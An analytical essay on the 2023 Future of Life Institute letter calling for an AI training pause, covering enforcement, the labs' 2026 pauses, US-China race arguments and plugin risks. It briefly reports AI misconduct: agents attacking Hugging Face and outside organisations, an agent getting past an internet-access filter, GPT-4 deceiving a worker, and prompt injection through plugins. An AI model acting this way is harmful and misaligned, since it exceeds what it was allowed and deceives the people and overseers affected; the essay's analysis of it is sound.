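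Checks this thorough are intrusive, as the letter's supporters knew. Mowshowitz listed among the reasonable objections that government enforcement could require "extreme dystopian nightmares". He replied that this objection did not apply to the first six months, because governments would not be enforcing that pause. This isn't quite right, since FLI explicitly asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. A better answer is that the level of intrusion depends on how small a computer the rule has to cover. Supervising a few companies with tens of thousands of chips each would be no stranger than supervising banks. Enforcement would become dystopian once a few dozen chips were enough to train the models being restricted, which was years away in 2023.

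Amodei himself made the comparison with banks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026. He proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", much as bank supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company was following its own safety commitments, including during training. Anthropic committed to the arrangement, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

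Embedded evaluators could have answered much of the 2023 objection about verifying a pause, since they could look at training logs and talk to engineers without needing special chips. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that neither company had given evaluators the full access it had promised. He thought the laboratories were doing good by letting evaluators in, but they also had intellectual property to protect, which made real employee-like access expensive and annoying. If companies that volunteered for inspection found full access this hard to give, a company under orders to stop would probably have resisted more.

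### Why the laboratories kept going in 2023

OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from a pause, had said that it was not training GPT-5. Altman told the Wall Street Journal that the letter was "preaching to the choir", according to the Butler Eagle's *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for halt in ‘dangerous race’*. He said OpenAI had been talking about these issues the loudest and for the longest. But he did not publicly promise that OpenAI would hold off, which would have required little sacrifice if it really had no plans to train a larger model in the next six months. A promise would have given other companies some assurance, but it would also have kept OpenAI from responding if one of them started training a larger model first.

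Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause either. In an interview with the podcast Hard Fork, reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), the hosts asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He liked the spirit of the letter and wanted regulation, but he saw no effective way to pause without government involvement.

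In May 2023 Google announced that its next model, Gemini, was in training. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. A pause based on compute would probably have been much harder on Google than on OpenAI, because Google would have had to stop in the middle of a run, while OpenAI could have complied by starting nothing new.

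The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed Pichai's problem in its FAQ. It wrote that the laboratories' leaders would like a pause but might feel pressure from competitors to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This account of the incentives is reasonable, because a company that loses by stopping alone may lose little if everyone stops. But it does not explain how to get everyone to stop. One company would have to promise first, or an outside authority would have to bind them all on the same day, and FLI named no such authority.

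FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had voluntarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms agreed on rules for resuming them. Many of them depended on public grants, so funding agencies could enforce the rules. They were also competing for discoveries rather than for customers and billions of dollars in investment. Asilomar shows that experts can hold back from a risky experiment, but it is much weaker evidence about companies.

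In 2023 governments could act quickly against an AI product offered to the public, but no regulator had a ready-made power to stop a private company from training a large model. Within days of the letter, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. In the United States, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group whose director had signed the letter, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT.

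FLI's leaders largely accepted this by the autumn. Max Tegmark, its president, told the Guardian in September 2023 that executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom", in which no company could pause alone. While defending the letter, he conceded the critics' main point about willingness. But he concluded that governments had to step in, while Ng thought government intervention would be worse than no pause.

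Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, had shifted his hopes to the British government's planned AI summit that November. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* quotes him as "pretty hopeful" that it was the best chance of slowing AI down. He dismissed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task", and he hoped for American legislation in 2024. He cited China's system for approving chatbots before their release as proof that a government could slow AI if it wanted to. But a laboratory can train a model and then wait for approval, so the system shows that a government can control public access, as Italy did, not that it can stop training, as a pause required.

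Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter's organisers had damaged their credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. That may be true, but neither Pichai nor Altman indicated that a politer letter would have changed his decision, and Pichai cited what other companies would do as his reason.

### The laboratories that stopped in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 supported the sceptics' argument. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's founders had worried about the dangers of AI, yet the company concluded that promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did would put it at too great a disadvantage. It later offered to slow down if all its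 competitors did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse.

Laboratories later paused parts of their training several times. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial, error and reward. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, wrote that month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning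 exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it had more safeguards.

These pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes stop training, but they are less useful as evidence about the 2023 letter. When a company's own agents have attacked another business, continuing can be riskier than stopping because it could lead to lawsuits, investigations and another incident. The company also knows what it has to repair. FLI asked laboratories to stop for far longer than two weeks, before anything had gone wrong, because of dangers that some of their leaders doubted.

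Anthropic's pause of late 2026 is closer to what FLI wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the paragraph about the delay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model should reliably act as its makers intend. He added that no incident had caused the delay.

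UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time. Mowshowitz had expected in 2023 that this would happen in any such pause.

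Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm even this much. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the schedule for January, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The best independent evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It also kept selling new products, with major releases on 22 September and 9 November. The delay may be genuine and still fall short of the "public and verifiable" pause in the letter.

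Amodei, who did delay a run, called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that stopped alone for six months would often lose its whole lead. This is the best argument for the critics' view of what a single laboratory would have done in 2023. It is also why FLI asked everyone to stop at once.

### A slowdown that includes everyone

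Three and a half years after Pichai declined to tell even his own engineers to stop, the heads of the largest laboratories say they want to slow down together. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for a way to gain time, and Amodei borrowed its name for his September essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal.

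Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of AI development, however, and only partly about pausing it. He wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He explained that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm it, not that training halts. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

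His argument about 2023 has some merit, but FLI also wanted the time for writing safety protocols and building government oversight. Regulators could have drafted audit rules or worked out who should inspect a data centre without waiting for a more dangerous model. In 2026, companies were improvising audit rules and inspection arrangements.

Competitors that agree to slow down also face a legal problem. Mowshowitz heard somebody argue in 2023 that the pause would be illegal, either because companies may not make such an agreement or because they must pursue their business whatever the risk. He called this "simply false". He was right that no law obliges a company to take every profitable risk, but he dismissed the concern about the agreement too quickly, because competition law restricts deals in which rivals jointly limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would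 be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to the Chinese-language UA.News report, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The report warned that such a deal could count as a cartel. None of the leading columnists made much of this objection in 2023, though it may have been stronger than several they did make.

A law would solve this problem and also bind unwilling companies. Amodei's November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he wants the government to be able to block training or releases. In the meantime, Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with exemptions for safety work. Amodei agrees with Ng that voluntary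 restraint will not bind everyone, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should intervene.

By early December 2026, the US government had shown little interest in enforcing a pause. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The auditors will monitor the safety of models and could eventually become the inspectors that a pause would need, but for now the published milestones include no limit on training for them to verify.

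Some researchers think Amodei has the order wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would have the country resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead over China.

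## Would a pause have let China catch up?

Lifland's plan would let American laboratories slow down only as far as the country's lead over China allows. In 2023 many of the letter's opponents thought any slowdown was too risky for the country. Meyer quoted the investor Daniel Petre, who asked, if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stopped, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would help other countries. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2023), in *Opinion letter from Ray Kurzweil on request for 6 month delay*, warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. Two Republicans in Congress, Senator Mike Rounds and Representative Jay Obernolte, made much the same objection in Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development*.

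### The bomb and the tiger

Iqbal built his Spectator column, *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause*, around Einstein's 1939 warning to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb. He treated FLI's letter as an imitation of that warning by people with less moral authority. He asked which governments would impose a moratorium, how anyone would police it, and whether "rogue nations like China" would comply. He concluded that research moratoriums are never a good idea, because people with fewer scruples soon do the research instead.

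That conclusion fits the history poorly. German scientists never came close to a bomb, and the American project continued even after Allied investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, after spies inside the American project had sped up its work. America's race against Germany had unintentionally helped a different rival catch up. Iqbal could fairly answer that nobody in Washington knew this in 1939, and that a government has to act on what it knows.

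Peter Franklin also made this argument in UnHerd, although he agreed with FLI about the danger. If China rather than the West developed the successors to GPT-4, he wrote, Westerners would have no hope of understanding those systems, "let alone managing the risks". The West therefore had to "carry on riding the tiger", which he thought uncomfortable but better than climbing off. He also wanted Britain to recruit people able to regulate AI, and criticized the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, for telling readers of the Sun that AI was nothing to fear. Franklin saw staying at the frontier as a way to make AI safer. Bailey assumed something similar in Reason when he wrote that safe development was "surely" more likely in America.

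Cowen considered how America's allies, and not only China, might respond to a pause. In *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), an extract from his Bloomberg column posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he asked what Israel or Japan would do if their most important ally stopped work. He feared that more countries would then build models like GPT, which was the outcome the signatories wanted to avoid. This worry is reasonable for a long pause, but six months is hardly enough time for a country without a frontier laboratory to buy the chips, assemble a team and finish a training run.

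News reports also carried the warning about China. Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-funded think tank in Washington. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he told America and its allies to keep advancing "rather than hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage". Two news reports quoted him. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* named Cisco, eBay and Google among the Center's backers. ITIF's *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) presented Castro as a voice for the industry's drive to innovate. Castro wrote only half a sentence about China and did not estimate how far behind it was.

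American technology companies had made this argument before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2018, while his company was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* says the same rhetoric is used to oppose calls for slower development. This history is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, though their warnings can be correct even when they are self-interested.

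Spencer Ante, a former head of insights at Meta, gave the China argument a little more detail in Fast Company Middle East's *POV*. He thought America might only just have retaken a lead that experts had given to China a few years earlier, and he imagined Chinese AI leapfrogging it during the pause, with lasting harm to democracy and security. Like most of the critics, he ran together claims that can be true or false separately:

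- Chinese laboratories would gain ground on American ones.
- China would agree to a pause and then cheat.
- American security depends on keeping the lead.

### How far behind China was in 2023

The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that a six-month pause was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", but it did not say how far behind the others were.

The best contemporary estimates of China's lag came out in June 2023. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023), published in Foreign Affairs, reported Chinese researchers' view that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the magazine Asterisk in *What We Get Wrong About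 AI & China* that Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on standard tests. Ding's shorter figure deserves more trust because it rests on test results rather than impressions, but it covers only the time taken to match a model from 2020. The two estimates are not independent, since Ding contributed to both.

The Foreign Affairs essay describes several Chinese models that had impressed people more than they should have. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations. Ding reviewed 26 models and found nothing like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human judgements to make GPT-3 a more useful assistant.

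Toner, Xiao and Ding also doubted that Chinese laboratories would keep up their speed if the Americans stopped. They compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, so they would probably slow down once there was less of it to copy. On this view, a six-month American pause would narrow the gap by less than six months, but would still narrow it somewhat because Chinese laboratories had not yet copied everything the Americans had published.

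Cheating by China would hardly have mattered in 2023. FLI's letter set the limit at GPT-4, so if Chinese laboratories were a year or more behind GPT-4, they could have worked at full speed for all six months without breaking the pause. *Stop the AI Pause*, by Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, cited the Soviet Union's breach of the treaty against biological weapons as a precedent. That example is relevant to a long agreement between equals, but not to a short pause at a level one side hasn't reached.

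### Was China slowing itself down?

On 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter became public, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to submit a system for a security assessment before offering it to the public, and its output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism". In *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, Meyer (2023) took this as an answer to Schmidt. He expected the rules to hold back Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, whose shares fell that day. He no longer found the Chinese threat "such a solid argument" against a pause elsewhere.

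Ezra Klein of The New York Times agreed. *Fear not the Chinese bots*, in Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero, quotes Klein's judgement that the Chinese rules were far more restrictive than anything America or Europe was considering. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed to a demand in the draft rules that developers verify the truth of their training material, which would be a serious problem for anyone who trains on text from the web. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

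Ding was more cautious, even though he had co-written the essay. He told Asterisk that Chinese regulators often soften a draft, and they softened this one. The final rules, in force from August 2023, asked companies to improve the accuracy of their training data rather than guarantee it, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone the same month. Meyer and Klein were right that the Chinese government was willing to restrict its own companies, but the rules covered what chatbots could tell people and did not limit the size of the models that laboratories could train.

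FLI hoped that China would come to share its reasons for stopping. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed the letter, so at least one prominent Chinese scientist took the danger seriously. Ding knew of others, including Zhou Zhihua, who leads a top research team at Nanjing University and had written that researchers should not even touch strong AI. About half of the 20 or so Chinese models Ding had examined on this point came with a discussion of ethics or safety, though mostly about bias and offensive content. None of this committed a Chinese company to anything, and Ding thought there was less discussion of long-term risk in China than in the West.

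Aguirre told Axios in September 2023 that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role at the British AI summit. China attended that November and joined the United States and more than twenty other countries in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The countries promised to cooperate on identifying risks but set no limits on training.

### When racing is the better choice

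Max Tegmark, FLI's president, rejected the idea that anyone could win an AI race. In a podcast interview recorded hours before the letter came out, he said that rapidly building AI systems that were not fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", according to *The case for halting AI development*, Madhav's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that with enough public pressure, every country would see that an out-of-control model was bad for everyone. His Time article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), attributes the danger to the machine's competence, not to malice or consciousness. If that is right, it makes little difference which country builds the system.

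A simple game illustrates the disagreement. Suppose America and China each decide once whether to pause or race. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any source. If both pause, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. Each country that races also creates some risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, which lowers each country's expected result by L. Each cell of the table lists America's result first.

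| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America pauses | 2, 2 | −L, 3 − L |
| America races | 3 − L, −L | 1 − 2L, 1 − 2L |

If China pauses, America gets 3 − L by racing and 2 by pausing. If China races, America gets 1 − 2L by racing and −L by pausing. Whatever China does, racing gives America 1 − L more than pausing, so America should race if L is below 1 and pause if L is above 1.

If L = 0.5, racing gives America 2.5 instead of 2 when China pauses, and 0 instead of −0.5 when China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 0, although each would have gotten 2 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Petre and Kurzweil had in mind. Tegmark's suicide race corresponds to L = 1.5. Racing then gives America 1.5 instead of 2 when China pauses, and −2 instead of −1.5 when China races, so America does better to pause even if China cheats.

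In this game, Petre's question about whether the Chinese would stop has no bearing on what America should do. That depends on L, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as losing the benefit of racing. Then L reaches 1 when each racer adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it is 10,000 times as bad, a 0.01% chance is enough. Tegmark was thinking of human extinction, so even a small probability would justify a pause. Castro saw no evidence of any such risk, which makes L close to zero and a pause foolish. Both were consistent, and neither could have persuaded the other by talking about China.

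The length of the pause doesn't much affect the answer, because a shorter pause gives up less of the lead but also avoids less of the danger. L was probably low for the step after GPT-4, since laboratories trained much larger models in 2023 and 2024 without a catastrophe. FLI could reply that it wanted the time mainly to prepare for later models, a benefit the game leaves out.

Franklin's argument does not fit the table, because he thought the West's presence at the frontier would reduce the danger from Chinese models. Suppose L stays at 1.5, but Western expertise halves the combined expected loss from 3 to 1.5 when both countries race. If China races, America then gets −0.5 by racing and −1.5 by pausing. If China pauses, America gets 1.5 by racing and 2 by pausing. America's best choice now depends on what China does, so Franklin's doubts about China become central to the argument. His case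 also requires that Western laboratories learn to control the technology as fast as they build it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, questioned that assumption from the hawkish side. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, published on his blog For Our Posterity, he started from the belief that advanced AI will be the most powerful weapon people have ever made. He wrote that America must beat China to it and must also be able to control it reliably, which it was not on track to do. He opposed a shutdown and proposed a crash programme of alignment research, together with self-regulation and independent testing at the laboratories. The events of 2026 suggest he was right to worry about control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company.

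### What the lead is worth

Cowen's claim that a slowdown would damage national security holds only if the gap between American and Chinese laboratories gives America some power it would otherwise lack. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole came closest to explaining how it might, writing that good actors with AI would have to block bad ones, who would turn America's own advances against it.

Wright replied in Nonzero that winning the AI race could itself cause America to lose to China. He thought a Chinese invasion was extremely unlikely and saw little reason for China to cripple an economy that buys so many of its goods. He found it more plausible that fast, loosely governed AI would throw American society into disorder while China stood back and watched. America, he wrote, was making itself "the canary in the AI coal mine". Wright offered this as a scenario and had no more evidence for its likelihood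 than Cowen had for his, but he showed that concern about China can support caution as well as speed.

Ding's research is a more serious problem for the security argument. He thinks a country's long-run power depends more on its ability to spread new advances through its economy, which he calls diffusion, than on its ability to make them. In the late nineteenth century the United States produced few major inventions, but it was very good at using European ones in industry. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but failed to spread what they discovered. By Ding's count, about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. He took this as a sign of how many ordinary engineers each country could train to adapt existing models.

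If Ding is right, America would have given up very little by pausing training. Companies could still have installed GPT-4 in every office and factory, and he thought America's advantage lay in that work. The exception is any ability that is useful as soon as one laboratory has it. A model that can break into computer networks, for example, gives its owner an advantage at once, without having to spread through the economy, so even a lead of a few months could matter to an army or an intelligence agency. Some 2026 systems are capable of this, but GPT-4 was not.

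America may also have lost its advantage in spreading AI through its economy. The writer Sebastian Mallaby visited China and reported in The New York Times in April 2026 that the country may be ahead in industrial uses of AI, from mining to railway maintenance, according to Newser's *Op-Ed*. The podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* describes delivery robots in the larger Chinese cities and, less commonly, robot waiters. This evidence is anecdotal compared with Ding's indicators, but it contradicts his expectation that China would struggle to spread AI as it had struggled with cloud computing.

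### Would six months still be too short?

The gap between American and Chinese laboratories has shrunk since 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding tests. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Mallaby also put the gap at only months.

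The table subtracts six months from each estimate. This is the worst case for America, in which American laboratories make no progress during a pause while Chinese ones continue at full speed.

| Estimate | Chinese lag | Lag after a six-month American stop |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | At least 24–36 months | At least 18–30 months |
| Ding, for models matching GPT-3 | 18–24 months | 12–18 months |
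| Epoch AI, largest gap since 2023 | 14 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 1 month |
| Epoch AI, smallest gap since 2023 | 4 months | China 2 months ahead |

FLI's claim in its FAQ was therefore right for 2023, even though the experts who supported it seem to have overestimated the gap. Now it would be barely true on the average figure and false on the smallest one. If only American companies paused for six months, they could lose their whole lead.

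The worst case is still unlikely to happen in full. American researchers would keep improving their methods during a pause, as Mowshowitz expected. Chinese laboratories still benefit from following American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' output to train a competitor. Passing a paused leader is also harder than catching up with it, because the overtaking laboratory needs a larger training run and has nobody to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's, and growing faster.

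If a pause began today, it would also matter whether China cheated. Chinese laboratories are now close enough to the frontier that a limit set there would soon restrict them, which was not the case in 2023.

This leaves the letter's supporters with an awkward timing problem. Astral Codex Ten, in its account of the 2023 debate, calls one argument against pausing "burning timeline in a race". A country that wants to reach strong AI first, and whose rival will not stop, loses part of its lead whenever it pauses. It would do better to save the pause for when models are dangerous enough for a delay to teach researchers something. America's lead shrank from a year or more in 2023, when models were too weak to make a pause urgent, to only a few months by 2026, when the danger was much plainer.

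### Chips and talks

Export controls on chips are the main way for America to keep its lead without China's consent. In the 2023 debate, advocates of a longer pause expected governments to use them against countries that refused to take part. The United States had begun restricting chip exports to China in October 2022. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Race* notes, in a correction to a remark by Ding, that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any customer in China, civilian or military. The chips mattered because Chinese developers had few alternatives. Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia's chips and three that used Chinese ones.

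The controls had gaps from the start. Chinese companies could legally rent the restricted chips from American cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia also designed a slower version, the H800, that it could sell in China without a licence until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers for a quarter of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with the belief that a lead of a few months is vital to national security, since selling China better chips also helps it catch up.

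Cowen held to his position in a March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (Cowen, 2026). Its summary says the government may be tempted to put brakes on AI development, but "our enemies won't". Mallaby, by contrast, argued that Washington could not realistically stop China from building powerful AI. He wanted it to give up its chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese executives and scholars had told him they worried about safety too.

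After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These arrangements go further than the critics of 2023 expected of Beijing, and they could make an accident less likely to turn into a confrontation. But the incident channel does not require either country to stop a training run, and Trump had rejected a slowdown that same month.

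## Was it already too late to stop?

In her Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson doubted that a pause would help because businesses were already connecting ChatGPT to their own systems. "The toothpaste is already out of the tube," she wrote. She did not mention China. Advisor Perspectives' reprint, *Elon Musk Wants to Pause AI* (2023), is dated 30 March, so she was among the first columnists to respond.

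She was writing about plugins, which OpenAI had announced on 23 March, the day after the date on FLI's letter. Until then ChatGPT could only produce text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains how plugins turned text into actions. A company wrote a description of its service and the requests it would accept, and OpenAI added that description to the text the model read during a conversation. If a user asked about flights, the model could send a search to a travel company's computers and use the result in its answer.

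Olson counted 11 companies in the first group, though OpenAI's announcement lists 12. They included the travel company Expedia and the Swedish payments firm Klarna, which planned to turn ChatGPT into a shopping assistant. Olson worried more about another tool, the code interpreter, which let ChatGPT run the programs it wrote. Edo Liberty, whose company was working with OpenAI on one of the plugins, told her he hoped there were enough guardrails. Marco Cardoso, a Microsoft engineer, found that ChatGPT could now send requests to any server on the internet. He told it to use only one domain, but he saw "nothing stopping" it from reaching a network it wasn't supposed to.

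OpenAI, however, said that the code interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access, and that the browsing tool could read web pages but not submit forms. Either Cardoso was testing something else, perhaps a plugin of his own, or the firewall did not work as OpenAI described. But the announcement also supports Olson's general worry. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions, and carry out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

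Olson concluded that it didn't really matter whether OpenAI paused for six months. She wanted people to worry about harms that had already begun, such as the copying of artists' work without payment and the concentration of AI in a few secretive companies. She did not argue for less regulation.

"Too late" can mean that products already on sale will spread, that people will leak or copy the models themselves, or that someone will build the next system no matter what anyone decides. Each of these could be true without the others.

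### Products already on sale

FLI's proposed pause did not cover released systems, so the spread of plugins does not contradict the letter. But it does raise the question of whether FLI was worried about the right danger. Arvind Narayanan, who thought the real danger lay in existing models, called the moratorium "just plain puzzling" in a tweet that Fast Company Middle East quotes.

The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that people could care about present and future harms at once, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. But its examples of danger all came from systems the pause would not have affected. Researchers had used a drug-discovery model to generate biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving an online test meant to block bots, and someone had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

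Casey Newton defended the pause better in Platformer. He knew about the plugins but still wanted a pause, so that people could see how GPT-4 and its rivals affected the world before anything larger arrived. He cited Aviv Ovadya, who had helped OpenAI look for flaws in GPT-4 and thought such testing insufficient. Ovadya wanted experts in fields such as education and journalism to see a model before its release so that they could prepare their institutions. Such preparation takes time, and much of it is wasted if a stronger model comes out before they finish. A pause on training could therefore have helped with the risks that Olson listed, even though it would not have removed any plugins.

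TechRadar's opinion piece *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training* draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that chatbots needed more training because they still presented false information as true and people would keep using them during a pause. This misreads the proposal, which allowed laboratories to keep improving GPT-4.

Plugins were also easier to withdraw than Olson's toothpaste comparison suggested. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could switch plugins off at any time, and it later retired them. By then its models had other ways to act online. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they did roughly what Cardoso had feared, on a much larger scale. Olson had seen that danger earlier than most columnists. But the agents ran on models far more capable than GPT-4, which FLI had wanted to delay.

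### Leaked and copied models

The leak of LLaMA in March 2023 is better evidence that a company can lose control of its technology for good. CyberScoop reported that Meta had given the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run or fine-tune it, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time that a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Newton noted that someone had it running on a laptop by the end of the month.

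Meta could not delete those copies. *Runaway LLaMA*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's terms. A team at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, but was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta. The article still favored openness, because earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm.

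The leaked model was much smaller than GPT-4, though. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 38 times as much as the leaked model. The leak gave everyone a model well below the level at which FLI wanted to stop, but not the chips needed to train one above it.

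If anything, the LLaMA leak supports FLI's decision to call for a pause on training rather than use, since nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. Since 2023, leaks have also mattered less than deliberate releases. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023, and many Chinese companies have since released open-weight models.

### Someone will build it anyway

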